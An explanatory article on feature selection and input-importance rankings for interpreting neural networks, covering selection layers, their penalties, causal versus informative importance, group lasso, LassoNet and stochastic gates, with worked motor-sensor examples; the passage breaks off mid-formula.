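# Feature selection for interpreting deep neural networks, and what interpretability costs in accuracy

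## What a ranking of inputs can tell you about a neural network

Feature selection is the practice of keeping some of a predictive model's input variables, or features, and discarding the rest. A feature might be a sensor reading or the activity of one gene. A feature ranking orders the inputs by how much the model appears to rely on them. Both ideas predate the current wave of deep learning. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) surveyed methods for problems with up to tens of thousands of inputs, and gave three reasons for selecting features: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. With deep neural networks, understanding has become the main reason, because the networks perform too many calculations for a person to follow. A ranking of the inputs is a modest substitute for following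 those calculations. Its value depends on whether it is correct and whether changing the network to produce it makes the predictions less accurate.

### A network that diagnoses a machine

Suppose an electric motor has five sensors: one for vibration, one for electric current, one for the humidity of the room, and two thermometers side by side on the bearing. Maintenance staff have kept several thousand records, each with the five readings and whether the bearing turned out to be worn.

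A neural network for this task receives the five readings in its input layer. Behind the input layer lie one or more hidden layers, made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every value it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*, the activation function. For a neuron in the first hidden layer the output is

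*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅ + *b*).

A common choice for *f*, called ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs, and the output layer uses the last hidden layer's values to label the bearing worn or sound. This is classification, because the network chooses between categories. The task would be regression if the network predicted a quantity, such as the bearing's remaining hours of life. A network with several hidden layers is called a deep neural network.

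Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions are from the recorded outcomes. A large network can also overfit, which means fitting chance patterns in its training records that will not recur. Engineers therefore hold back some records as test data and judge the finished network on those. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning*, Figueroa Barraza, López Droguett and Martins (2021) worked on a real version of the problem, with 8,887 records of bearing vibration, 100 inputs calculated from the vibration signal and 12 possible states of health. They kept 883 records for testing and used the rest for training and for validation, which means checking the network while still adjusting it.

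### Why rank the inputs

If a ranking for the motor network puts room humidity at the top, it may be because most of the worn bearings came from one damp workshop and the network has learned to recognise that workshop. The test score would not reveal this if the test records came from the same places. An auditor who sees the ranking would at least know to ask about humidity.

Something similar happened with a water-monitoring data set. Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026), in *AquaSense-ICS*, trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees, not a neural network) to predict a water-quality label, and it was right on 99.8% of the test records. In the ranking, air temperature and altered copies of it among the inputs accounted for half of the total importance, while four columns for chlorine and turbidity accounted for 0.3%. The label had been calculated from the inputs, including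 air temperature, by a threshold rule, and the model had recovered that rule. On a later release of the data, the same kind of model scored 0.976 out of 1 when training and test records were mixed at random, and 0.341 when all the test records came after the training records. Proving the fault took more than the ranking, because somebody had to know that air temperature should not determine water quality and look up how the label was made.

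Engineers compare rankings with known physics. A worn bearing should show up in vibration data, so a diagnostic network that doesn't use vibration is suspect. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) treats this comparison as a separate step. It uses "interpretability" for understanding how a model gets from inputs to outputs, and "explainability" for connecting that understanding to existing knowledge of the subject. A ranking helps with interpretability, but the engineer has to supply the physics needed for explainability.

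Ranking inputs can also save money. If the network does as well without the humidity sensor, the factory can stop buying, wiring and calibrating humidity sensors.

### Ways of selecting and explaining

Selection methods fall into three families. A filter scores the inputs before training, for instance by how strongly each reading correlates with wear. Filters are fast, but the common ones score each input by itself. A wrapper trains the model repeatedly on different sets of inputs and keeps the set that predicts best. Five sensors give 31 possible sets, which is manageable, but a hundred inputs give more than 10³⁰, so practical wrappers add or remove one input at a time. An embedded method selects inputs during training. For example, a feature-selection layer before the first hidden layer multiplies each input by its own learned weight.

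A network's inputs can be ranked during training or afterward. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues train their layer together with the rest of the network. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci, 2026) instead fits a similar layer to a finished network whose weights stay frozen. Methods that work on a finished model are called post-hoc, and they are the only option for a network that nobody wants to retrain. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues object that post-hoc methods only approximate the original model and may give reasons that do not match its inner workings. The objection is fair for methods that build a simpler substitute model, but weaker for a post-hoc layer, which sends the data through the original network. The weights that layer learns can still mislead, however.

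A ranking for the whole model is a global explanation, but a mechanic may want to know why the network classified one particular motor as worn. LIME, a widely used method for explaining single predictions, slightly varies the readings for that case and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. SHAP, the best-known alternative, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the inputs to the prediction one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages over the possible orders. Averaging the size of these single-case scores over many records gives a global ranking, which is how Neji and colleagues obtained theirs. An input that decides a few rare cases but has no effect on the others can rank low in such an average.

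### Used, informative or causal

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) sorts importance scores by whether they describe single cases or all cases together, and by whether they explain the model or the data. The second distinction causes more trouble in practice. "Temperature is important" might mean that the network uses the temperature reading, that temperature carries information about wear, or that temperature causes wear.

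Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the meanings precise by asking what it would take for an input to be irrelevant:

- The network does not use an input if changing it, with all the others held fixed, never changes the output.
- An input carries no information on its own if the outcome is statistically independent of it. It carries no *additional* information if the outcome is independent of it once the other inputs are known.
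- An input is not a cause if setting it to a different value from outside would leave the probabilities of the outcomes as they were.

The two thermometers on the bearing show how much the answers can differ. Suppose the thermometers always give the same reading, and that wear heats the bearing. One training run might produce network A, whose wear score depends only on thermometer 2. Another might produce network B, which uses the average of the two readings instead. The two networks will make identical predictions on every record the factory ever collects.

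| Question | Thermometer 1 | Thermometer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does network A use it? | No | Yes |
| Does network B use it? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it informative on its own? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it add information once the other is known? | No | No |
| Does its reading cause wear? | No | No |

An engineer who takes the fourth row to mean that both thermometers are useless, and removes them, will deprive the network of all its temperature information. Warming thermometer 2 with a hair dryer would change network A's output without affecting the bearing.

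Copies also make the order of a ranking unstable. When Neji and colleagues repeated their analysis on the real readings alone, a rescaled copy of air temperature came first and the original column fell to third. The combined share of a column and its copies was much more stable than any single rank. Only perfectly correlated inputs are truly redundant, and real thermometers are not perfectly correlated. Guyon and Elisseeff show that averaging two readings with equal, independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of √2, so a second thermometer can still be useful.

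A model can use inputs that carry no information about the outcome. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, simulated 10,000 records in which two inputs were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome. A linear model trained on part of the data learned to add 0.36 times one input and subtract 0.36 times the other. Because the inputs were nearly identical, these two terms almost cancelled. One popular importance method shuffles the values of a single input among the records and measures how much worse the predictions get. Shuffling either input broke the cancellation and made the predictions worse, so the method marked both as relevant. The result correctly described the model, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that either input was related to the outcome.

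A ranking can also give credit to an input that the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Shapley values calculated by breaking the correlations between inputs gave body mass index no credit, while those calculated by preserving the correlations gave it some, because it is correlated with inputs that the model does use.

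Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. For loan applicants, changing inputs in the order given by the correlation-breaking version lowered the model's predicted risk of default much faster. For a biologist looking for genes behind a drug response, the correlation-respecting version found more of the 40 relevant genes among 1,000. But the drug response was simulated from those 40 genes, so the informative genes were certain to include the causes, which real data do not guarantee. Trusting the ranking from one good model does not help either, because *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) compares four models trained on the same data and finds meaningfully different importances in each.

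The most harmful way to misread a ranking is to treat it as a list of causes. For *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues trained ten models, including a neural network, to recognise people who had had a heart attack from the survey answers of 442,067 Americans. Two of the inputs were a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, both of which tend to enter a person's history after heart disease has been discovered. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, from roughly 0.89 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The inputs were therefore highly informative, but avoiding the scan would not prevent a heart attack. The researchers identified both inputs before fitting any model, by considering the order in which events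 happen. A ranking could have put both at the top without showing that they were consequences. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (2025) makes the same point about hospital records, where some predictors of heart failure are causes of the disease and others are effects.

A cause can also rank at the bottom. Suppose a failing oil pump lowers the oil pressure, and low pressure wears the bearing. Once the network has the oil pressure, the state of the pump adds nothing to the prediction, even though repairing the pump would save the bearing. A cause that nobody measured cannot appear in the ranking. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) gives the example of a regression on scurvy that omits vitamin C, which prevents the disease and is destroyed by boiling.

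### What a ranking leaves out

Even a correct ranking does not show whether a high reading is evidence for or against a fault, or at what level a reading begins to matter. A larger gap is that it does not show how the inputs work together. The standard example is XOR, or "exclusive or". Suppose the motor has two yes/no signals, one for whether the oil valve is open and one for whether the oil pump is running, and there is a fault exactly when the two differ.

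| Valve open | Pump running | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four situations are equally common, half of all records show a fault, and so do half of those with an open valve and half of those with a closed one. Neither the valve nor the pump predicts a fault on its own, but together they determine whether there is one. A filter that scores inputs one at a time would drop both, which is why Guyon and Elisseeff use a version of this example to warn against discarding inputs based on their individual scores.

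A network with two hidden neurons can compute XOR. One neuron computes ReLU(valve + pump), the other computes ReLU(valve + pump − 1), and the output is the first value minus twice the second, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows. Rankings taken from a trained network can therefore succeed where the simple filter fails. Suwa and colleagues hid an XOR pair among 50 yes/no inputs, and both the layer trained with the network and the layer added afterwards identified the pair in every repetition.

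The engineer then has a list with the valve and the pump tied at the top, but the list would be the same whether the machine fails only when both signals are on or when either one is. The ranking has narrowed 50 inputs to two without showing how the hidden layers combine them.

Those hidden layers are also why people expect interpretability to lower accuracy. A deep network predicts well because it can combine many inputs in complicated ways, and removing inputs or simplifying the combinations reduces that ability. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues call this the accuracy/interpretability trade-off, while Gambhir and colleagues describe a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of relationships a model can represent.

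## Adding a feature-selection layer and training it

The engineer ranks the inputs by the layer's final weights, both for the jointly trained layer of Figueroa Barraza and colleagues and for the post-hoc layer of Suwa and colleagues. The weights are easy to sort but harder to interpret, because the hidden layers that follow can cancel them out.

### One weight per input

Each neuron in the feature-selection layer receives only one input and has no bias, unlike a neuron in a hidden layer. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues used hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons for the bearing-vibration data, which have 100 inputs. The feature-selection layer added 100 weights to a network that already had about 8,900.

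Training a network with this layer takes five steps:

1. Put all inputs on a common scale. A pressure in pascals is a number a thousand times larger than the same pressure in kilopascals, and a weight a thousand times smaller would give the same result, so weights on unscaled inputs are not comparable.
2. Start every layer weight at 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs. The equal start reflects the assumption that nobody knows beforehand which inputs matter.
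3. Send the training records through the layer and the rest of the network. Calculate the loss and add the penalty λ·|*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ − 1|, where the *w*'s are the layer weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Adjust the layer weights and the hidden layers' weights together to reduce this total, and repeat. The four networks in the study went through their training records between 800 and 10,000 times.
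5. Sort the inputs by their final layer weights.

This example shows the arithmetic for just one of the motor's thermometers and a network with one hidden neuron. The neuron uses ReLU and has a bias of 0.05, and the wear score is half its output. The readings below come from a motor with a worn bearing and are given in standard deviations above or below the average.

| Input | Reading | Layer weight | After the layer | Neuron's weight | Contribution |
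|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Current | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Humidity | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The contributions add up to 0.75, and the bias brings the sum to 0.80. ReLU leaves this sum unchanged because it is positive. The wear score is 0.40 and the correct score for a worn bearing is 1, so the squared error is 0.36. The layer weights add up to 1, so the penalty is zero.

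The score was too low, so training changes each layer weight according to how much increasing that weight would raise the score. Increasing the weight for vibration by a small amount raises the score by 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8 times that amount. The factor is 0.6 for temperature, 0.2 for current and −0.1 for humidity. One training step with a step size of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.346 for vibration, 0.322 for temperature, 0.274 for current and 0.238 for humidity. After this single record, vibration ranks first. The weights now add up to 1.18, so the penalty has risen to 0.18λ. The same step also changes the hidden neuron's weights.

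The example leaves out the layer's activation function, which the engineer has to choose along with λ. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues used the hyperbolic tangent for the bearings and for a gas treatment plant, and a sigmoid and a linear function for two sets of simulated jet-engine data. The linear function leaves its input unchanged, and the other two are S-shaped curves that are almost straight near zero. The researchers describe the layer weights as lying between 0 and 1, but only the sigmoid confines its output to that range, so networks using the other two functions need a separate limit on the weights.

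The gas plant removes carbon dioxide from natural gas with a liquid called amine, and the network used ten measurements to predict how much carbon dioxide remained. In the finished ranking, the temperature difference between the incoming gas and the amine came last, with the lowest weight. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues explain that the network could calculate this difference from the two temperatures, which were also inputs. The measurement therefore ranked last because it was redundant, and it might still matter a great deal to the process.

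### What the penalty can and cannot do

Figueroa Barraza and colleagues intend the penalty to stop the weights from all settling at 1 or all shrinking toward 0, and to lead to sparse solutions, in which irrelevant inputs have a weight of zero. The penalty does prevent both extremes, but sparsity does not follow from the formula, as four possible sets of weights show.

| Layer weights | Sum | Penalty |
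|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | λ |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | λ |

A layer that uses all four inputs equally has the same penalty as a layer that uses only one.

The researchers' case for sparse solutions rests on a well-known property of L1 regularisation, which adds λ·(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|) to the loss. This penalty pulls each weight toward zero with constant strength, however small the weight has become. A weight that does little for the predictions therefore goes all the way down. (The alternative, L2 regularisation, penalises the squares of the weights. Its pull fades as a weight shrinks, so small weights tend to stay small without reaching zero.)

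The 2021 penalty pushes the weights down in the same way only while they add up to more than 1. When they add up to less than 1, it pushes every weight up, including those of useless inputs. It also acts equally on all positive weights, so it cannot separate a useful input from a useless one.

In the bearing network, the penalty can hardly have mattered, because λ was 0.000001. Even with all 100 weights at 1, the penalty would have been 0.000099, while cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is about 2.5 for a network that guesses evenly among 12 states. The ranking of the bearing inputs must therefore have come almost entirely from the prediction loss.

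The λ values were 0.00001 and 0.001 for the two jet-engine networks. The published value for the gas plant is 20,000, although Figueroa Barraza and colleagues define λ as a number between 0 and 1. This may be a misprint, or the researchers may have left the carbon dioxide target in parts per million, where the acceptable limit was 2,500. An error of 150 parts per million would then add 22,500 to a squared-error loss, and a λ of 20,000 would be in proportion. A penalty that strong would hold the sum of the weights very close to 1, but it would still not favour a short list of features.

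Making the weights add up to 1 need not favour short lists in a jointly trained network. Any weight on humidity leaves less for vibration, but the hidden layers can make up for the smaller weight, so the predictions need not suffer.

### Identical networks with different rankings

With a linear activation function, a neuron in the first hidden layer that gives input 1 the weight *v*₁ receives *v*₁*w*₁*x*₁ from that input. Only the product *v*₁*w*₁ affects the prediction, so halving the layer weight *w*₁ and doubling the hidden weight *v*₁ leaves every output unchanged.

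| Input | Layer weight | Next layer's weight | Product | Rank by layer weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Vibration ranks first, although a change in temperature of one standard deviation moves the neuron's sum twice as far.

Because of this freedom, the indirect argument for short lists also fails. Suppose a trained network has layer weights (1, 0, 0, 0). We can change them to 0.25 each, multiply the hidden weights of the first input by 4, and set the hidden weights of the other three to zero. The new network makes the same predictions and has the same penalty, so the total that training minimises is unchanged, but all four inputs now tie in the ranking.

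Pad, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *SAND* about their own selection layer, which adds random noise to the inputs. They write that without the noise, the layer's multipliers would be "absorbed in the weights of the first layer".

*Frameworks for Interpretability of Deep Learning-Based Prognostics and Health Management*, a doctoral thesis from the University of São Paulo, gives a reason to prefer models that are interpretable in themselves: equally accurate models can have different explanations. Building a jointly trained layer into the model does not prevent this, since the two networks above compute the same function but their built-in rankings disagree.

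In practice these rankings are often sensible, as in the XOR test, where the jointly trained layer found the right pair every time. The way training changes the weights may be part of the reason. In *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025) analyse networks in which one multiplier scales a whole group of weights, such as all the weights leading from one input. They prove that, without penalties and with extremely small training steps, the sum of the group's squared weights minus the squared multiplier stays constant throughout training.

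Suppose the vibration input starts with a layer weight of 0.25 and hidden weights of length 1, so the difference between their squares is 0.9375. If training raises the layer weight to 0.75, the length of the hidden weights must grow to 1.22 to keep that difference. Because the two grow together, sorting inputs by layer weight gives the same order as sorting them by the product of layer weight and length, if every input starts with the same difference.

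But hidden weights normally start at random values. If those for temperature start with length 2 and its layer weight ends at 0.5, temperature ranks below vibration even though its product is larger (1.02 versus 0.92). The rule also may not hold for Adam, the training method Suwa and colleagues use, because Adam sets the step size separately for each weight.

Limiting the hidden weights removes the ambiguity. Kolb and colleagues put an L2 penalty on both the multipliers and the weights that they scale, so an even split of each product has the smallest penalty. For vibration in the table above, the squares add up to 4.25 for the split 0.5 × 2, but only 2 for 1 × 1, which gives the same product. For temperature the lowest-penalty split is 1.41 × 1.41, so temperature now ranks first, as it should. Kolb and colleagues prove that any finished solution must be balanced in this way. They also prove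 that, with one multiplier per group, the method has the same solutions as the group lasso. That established penalty can remove all the weights of an input at once, so the method does favour short lists.

Adding noise to the inputs means the hidden layer can no longer cancel a multiplier without harming the predictions. In Pad and colleagues' layer, an input with a multiplier of 0.2 reaches the network as 0.2 times the reading plus 0.8 times a random number. A hidden weight five times as large would restore the reading to full strength, but it would also make the noise four times as large as the original random number.

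An engineer with a jointly trained network can at least rank the inputs by each one's selection-layer weight multiplied by the norm of the first-hidden-layer weights applied to that input. This corrects the error in the table, but it ignores how later layers use each neuron's output.

### Fitting the layer to a finished network

A third way to remove the ambiguity is to freeze the hidden layers, as Suwa and colleagues do. Training then adjusts only the feature-selection layer's weights, using the loss from the network's final output.

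| | Jointly trained layer | Post-hoc layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Train at the same time | Frozen |
| Starting weights | 1/*n* | 1 |
| Activation function | Hyperbolic tangent, sigmoid or linear | ReLU |
| Penalty | λ·\|*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ − 1\| | λ·(\|*w*₁\| + … + \|*w*ₙ\|) |
| After the analysis | Part of the network | Removable |

With starting weights of 1, the frozen network first receives its usual inputs and produces its usual outputs. Starting at 1/*n* would work poorly when there are many inputs. One of the study's data sets has 54,676 measurements of gene activity, so each input would shrink to about 0.00002 of its normal size. The frozen network would then receive values close to zero, unlike anything in its training data, and couldn't learn larger hidden weights to compensate, as a jointly trained network can.

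Suwa and colleagues apply ReLU to the layer weight before multiplying it by the input, so the multiplier can't be negative. Negative multipliers would make a ranking hard to read. If an input had a multiplier of −0.8, the network would still use it, with its sign reversed, but a list sorted from highest to lowest would put it last.

ReLU also helps with a weakness of the L1 penalty. The penalty's pull does not fade near zero, so ordinary training steps tend to overshoot. For example, a weight of 0.004 that moves by 0.01 at each step alternates between 0.004 and −0.006. Kolb and colleagues point out that this overshooting keeps standard training with such penalties from reaching exact zeros. ReLU turns the slightly negative values into exact zeros.

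The ordinary L1 penalty suits a frozen network because no hidden weight can grow to offset a shrinking weight in the selection layer. Each reduction therefore changes what the network receives, and an input keeps a high weight only if lowering it would increase the loss. After the analysis, the engineer can remove the layer, leaving the original network unchanged.

### What the post-hoc weights measure

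Freezing the network fixes the scale of the weights, but it also changes their meaning. A post-hoc weight measures a change relative to the original network, so 1 leaves an input as it was, 0 removes it, and 1.5 amplifies it by half. If the frozen network gives vibration a hidden weight of 2 and temperature a hidden weight of 10, their feature-selection weights still both start at 1 and become different only during fitting.

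A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that reducing one layer weight from 1 to *w*, with the others unchanged, raises the loss by ½*h*(1 − *w*)². The number *h* measures how sensitive the loss is to that input. Adding the penalty λ*w* and looking for the lowest total gives

*w* = 1 − λ/*h*,

or zero if *h* is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.1, an input with a sensitivity of 1 ends at 0.9, an input with a sensitivity of 0.2 ends at 0.5, and an input with a sensitivity of 0.05 ends at zero. The weights therefore rank the inputs by sensitivity. The choice of λ determines how many inputs fall to zero, and the layer provides no order among those.

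The calculation treats each input separately, which is wrong for inputs that carry the same information. Suppose a frozen network adds 2 times the reading of the first of the two thermometers that always agree to 1 times the reading of the second. With both layer weights at 1, the network receives 3 times the temperature. Layer weights of 1.5 for the first thermometer and 0 for the second give the same result, but their sum is 1.5 instead of 2, so the L1 penalty favours them. The second thermometer then ranks last, with a weight of zero, although the original network uses it for every prediction. A weight of zero means the input could be dropped once the layer has adjusted the others.

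The meaning of the weights also depends on the loss. The layer could be fitted to the true labels (the recorded outcomes) or to the original network's outputs. Suwa and colleagues do not make clear which they used, but the true labels are more likely. They describe the weights in their abstract as learned from the original model's outputs, but their procedure includes no term that compares new outputs with old ones, and the loss they name is a weighted cross-entropy, which normally compares predictions with true labels. They also present the layer as a possible way to improve predictions, whereas a layer fitted to the old outputs would reproduce the old mistakes.

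The choice of training target matters for an audit. Suppose the motor network has learned to recognise the damp workshop by its humidity, and an engineer fits a post-hoc layer with records from other workshops, where humidity is unrelated to wear. If the layer is trained to predict the true labels, lowering the weight for humidity improves its predictions, so humidity falls to the bottom of the ranking even though the original network depends on it. If the layer is trained to match the original network's outputs, lowering that weight makes the match worse, so humidity keeps a high weight and the auditor can see that the network depends on it.

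Fitting to the labels makes sense for improving a finished network by reducing the influence of misleading inputs. Fitting to the network's original outputs is better for finding out which inputs it uses. This also lets the engineer include motors whose bearings nobody has inspected, because it doesn't require labels.

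## Other ways to make a network select its inputs

A feature-selection layer ranks the inputs, but the engineer still has to decide how many to keep. If the layer is trained jointly with the rest of the network, the hidden weights may also have cancelled out the layer weights that determine the ranking. Several other methods discard inputs during training. They must keep the hidden layers from undoing the selection, and they differ mainly in how they do so.

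### Penalising the first hidden layer

An input can reach the rest of the network only through its weights in the first hidden layer, so setting all of those weights to zero removes it. The L1 penalty, also known as the lasso, shrinks each weight separately and can leave an input attached to a single neuron. Group lasso penalises all the weights of an input together:

loss + λ·(‖*v*₁‖ + ‖*v*₂‖ + … + ‖*v*ₙ‖).

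Here *v*ᵢ is the list of weights from input *i* to the first hidden layer, and ‖*v*ᵢ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose humidity has hidden weights of 0.3 and 0.4, and neither affects the prediction loss. If the L1 penalty subtracts 0.1 from each weight at every step, the weights are 0 and 0.1 after three steps, so humidity is still in the network. Group lasso subtracts 0.1 from the length of the weight vector, which starts at 0.5, and keeps the weights in proportion. The weights fall to 0.24 and 0.32 after one step and reach zero together after five. Ordinary training steps would overshoot zero, so engineers use proximal gradient descent, which alternates between an ordinary step on the prediction loss and a shrinking step that stops at zero.

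Plain group lasso uses the same λ for every input. A λ strong enough to remove humidity also shrinks the weights for vibration, which makes the predictions worse. An engineer who chooses λ for the best predictions will therefore tend to pick one too weak to remove the irrelevant inputs. *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) reports this problem in 100 simulated data sets with 5,000 records each, where 10 of the 50 inputs were relevant. In one run, group lasso dropped every input. In the other 99, it kept all 10 relevant inputs but also some irrelevant ones.

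Adaptive group lasso adds a second round of training, in which each input has its own penalty:

loss + ζ·(‖*v*₁‖/‖*v̂*₁‖^γ + … + ‖*v*ₙ‖/‖*v̂*ₙ‖^γ).

The lengths ‖*v̂*ᵢ‖ come from a first round with plain group lasso, ζ sets the overall strength, and γ determines how much the penalties differ. With γ = 2, an input's penalty is multiplied by 0.25 if its weights had a length of 2 after the first round, and by 100 if they had a length of 0.1. In the simulation, this method found exactly the right ten inputs in 63 of the 100 runs, and its mistakes were dropping relevant inputs.

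Dinh and Ho also prove that the two-round procedure is selection-consistent. This means that as the number of records grows, the probability of keeping exactly the relevant inputs approaches 1. They first show that plain group lasso drives the weights of irrelevant inputs toward zero at a known rate, while those of relevant inputs stay clear of it. In the second round, the penalties on irrelevant inputs therefore grow without limit. Removing a small weight can only raise the prediction loss by a limited multiple of that weight, so at some point removing it always lowers the total. The theorem has several conditions:

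- The outcome is the output of some network of the chosen design plus random noise.
- Every combination of input values within the range is possible. This excludes the two thermometers that always agree, and also yes/no inputs.
- The activation functions are analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The hyperbolic tangent qualifies, but ReLU has a corner at zero and does not.
- The network and the number of inputs stay the same as the records accumulate, which excludes studies with far more genes than patients.

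The penalties must also weaken at suitable rates as the data grow. The theorem applies to the weights with the lowest possible total, which training may not find, and it does not specify how many records are enough. Still, it covers much more than Dinh and Ho's first version, in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020), which required a single hidden layer with exactly as many neurons as the true function needs. Dinh and Ho do not prove that plain group lasso fails, and they describe their simulations only as a hint that it may be a poor choice for selection.

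The proof also confines all the network's weights to a fixed range. This matters in practice because, without such a limit, training a ReLU network can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10. The predictions stay the same, but the neuron's incoming weights contribute much less to the penalty. An L2 penalty on the later layers discourages this rescaling by penalizing the larger outgoing weights.

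Adaptive group lasso is suitable when the main goal is to find the relevant inputs, provided there are many records and no two inputs are nearly identical.

### LassoNet

LassoNet adds a linear model alongside the network, and its prediction is the sum of the two:

θ₁*x*₁ + … + θₙ*x*ₙ + *g*(*x*),

where *g* is the ordinary network. The linear part is called a skip connection because it bypasses the hidden layers. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, put an L1 penalty on the skip weights and use them to limit the hidden weights. Training minimises

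loss + λ·(|θ₁| + … + |θₙ|), subject to |*v*ᵢₖ| ≤ *M*·|θᵢ|,

where *v*ᵢₖ is the weight from input *i* to neuron *k* of the first hidden layer. With *M* = 10, a skip weight of 0.05 allows hidden weights of up to 0.5. A skip weight of zero allows none, so the input drops out of the whole network. Setting *M* to zero leaves only a linear model with the lasso, and a very large *M* effectively removes the limit.

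This rule still lets LassoNet keep the valve and the pump in the XOR example, although neither has a linear relationship with the fault. A linear lasso would drop both, but LassoNet fits the linear part and the network together. The two-neuron XOR network described earlier has hidden weights of 1, which require skip weights of only 0.1 when *M* is 10. The skip connection then adds 0.1 × (valve + pump) to the output, and the network can compensate by multiplying the first neuron's value by 0.9 instead of 1. The predictions are still 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the penalty for keeping the pair is 0.2λ.

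Training begins with all the inputs and no penalty. The procedure then raises the penalty λ by a small percentage, trains briefly from the previous weights, and repeats until no inputs are left. After every ordinary training step, a correction shrinks the skip weights and enforces the limit on the hidden weights. This produces a series of networks, from one that uses every input to one that uses none. Lemhadri and colleagues estimate that training the series takes about as much computation as training a single model, because each network starts from a nearly finished one. They also tried starting with few inputs and adding more, as is standard for the linear lasso, but those networks got stuck in poor solutions.

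The L1 penalty shrinks the weights of the inputs it keeps as well as those it removes. Lemhadri and colleagues therefore recommend retraining on the selected inputs when prediction matters, and did so in their own experiments. They also warn that the method does not measure statistical significance, so an input that remains until late in the series may still have been selected by chance.

LassoNet is a good choice when nobody has decided how many inputs to keep. The engineer can plot validation accuracy against the number of inputs and use the curve to choose that number.

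### Gates that open at random

The penalties described so far act on the size of the weights, but the engineer wants to reduce the number of inputs. That number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), by Yamada and colleagues, avoids this problem by making the selection random. Each input passes through a gate that is open with some probability, and the expected number of open gates changes smoothly with those probabilities.

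Gates that are always fully open or fully closed would still make training erratic, because each random draw gives a very noisy estimate of the slope. The method therefore allows values in between. For every training step it draws

*z*ᵢ = max(0, min(1, μᵢ + εᵢ))

and multiplies input *i* by *z*ᵢ. Training adjusts μᵢ, and εᵢ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The penalty is λ times the sum of the probabilities that the gates are open, Φ(μᵢ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After training, the noise disappears and the gate becomes max(0, min(1, μᵢ)).

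| μ | Probability of an open gate during training (σ = 0.5) | Gate after training |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.999 | 1 |

Every gate starts at μ = 0.5. Yamada and colleagues chose σ = 0.5 because that value makes the penalty steepest there, which helps it close the gates of irrelevant inputs early.

Larger hidden weights cannot make up for a closed gate, since they would only multiply zero. The noise also means that a relevant input can recover if its gate closes early in training. Without noise, a gate that reaches zero stays closed, because training gets no information about whether opening it would help. Noise occasionally opens the gate, which provides that information. In one linear regression with 60 records, the gate of a relevant input closed early and reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data.

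Yamada and colleagues also prove that searching over probabilities has the same solution as searching over sets of inputs. The proof assumes that there is a set of *k* inputs, each of which adds information even when all the other inputs are known, and that the inputs outside this set add nothing. Two identical thermometers violate this assumption, because neither adds information once the other is known. The result also describes an ideal search with unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution.

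Stochastic gates are convenient when the same network should both select the inputs and make the predictions, because it needs no retraining. But λ controls the number of inputs only indirectly, so reaching a particular number takes several training runs. When the inputs predict the outcome only weakly, the gates may settle between 0 and 1. In that case, Yamada and colleagues suggest stopping training early and keeping the inputs whose gates are above 0.5.

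The technique is still in use. *GRAFT* (2026) builds it into a model for survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a failure or a death. All the records in a training batch share the same random gates, so the selection reflects the whole population instead of individual cases.

Wydmański and Śmieja (2025), in *AutoNFS*, use a different kind of gate that hardens gradually. A small second network produces a score *s*ᵢ for every input, and the gate is

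*m*ᵢ = sigmoid((*s*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/τ),

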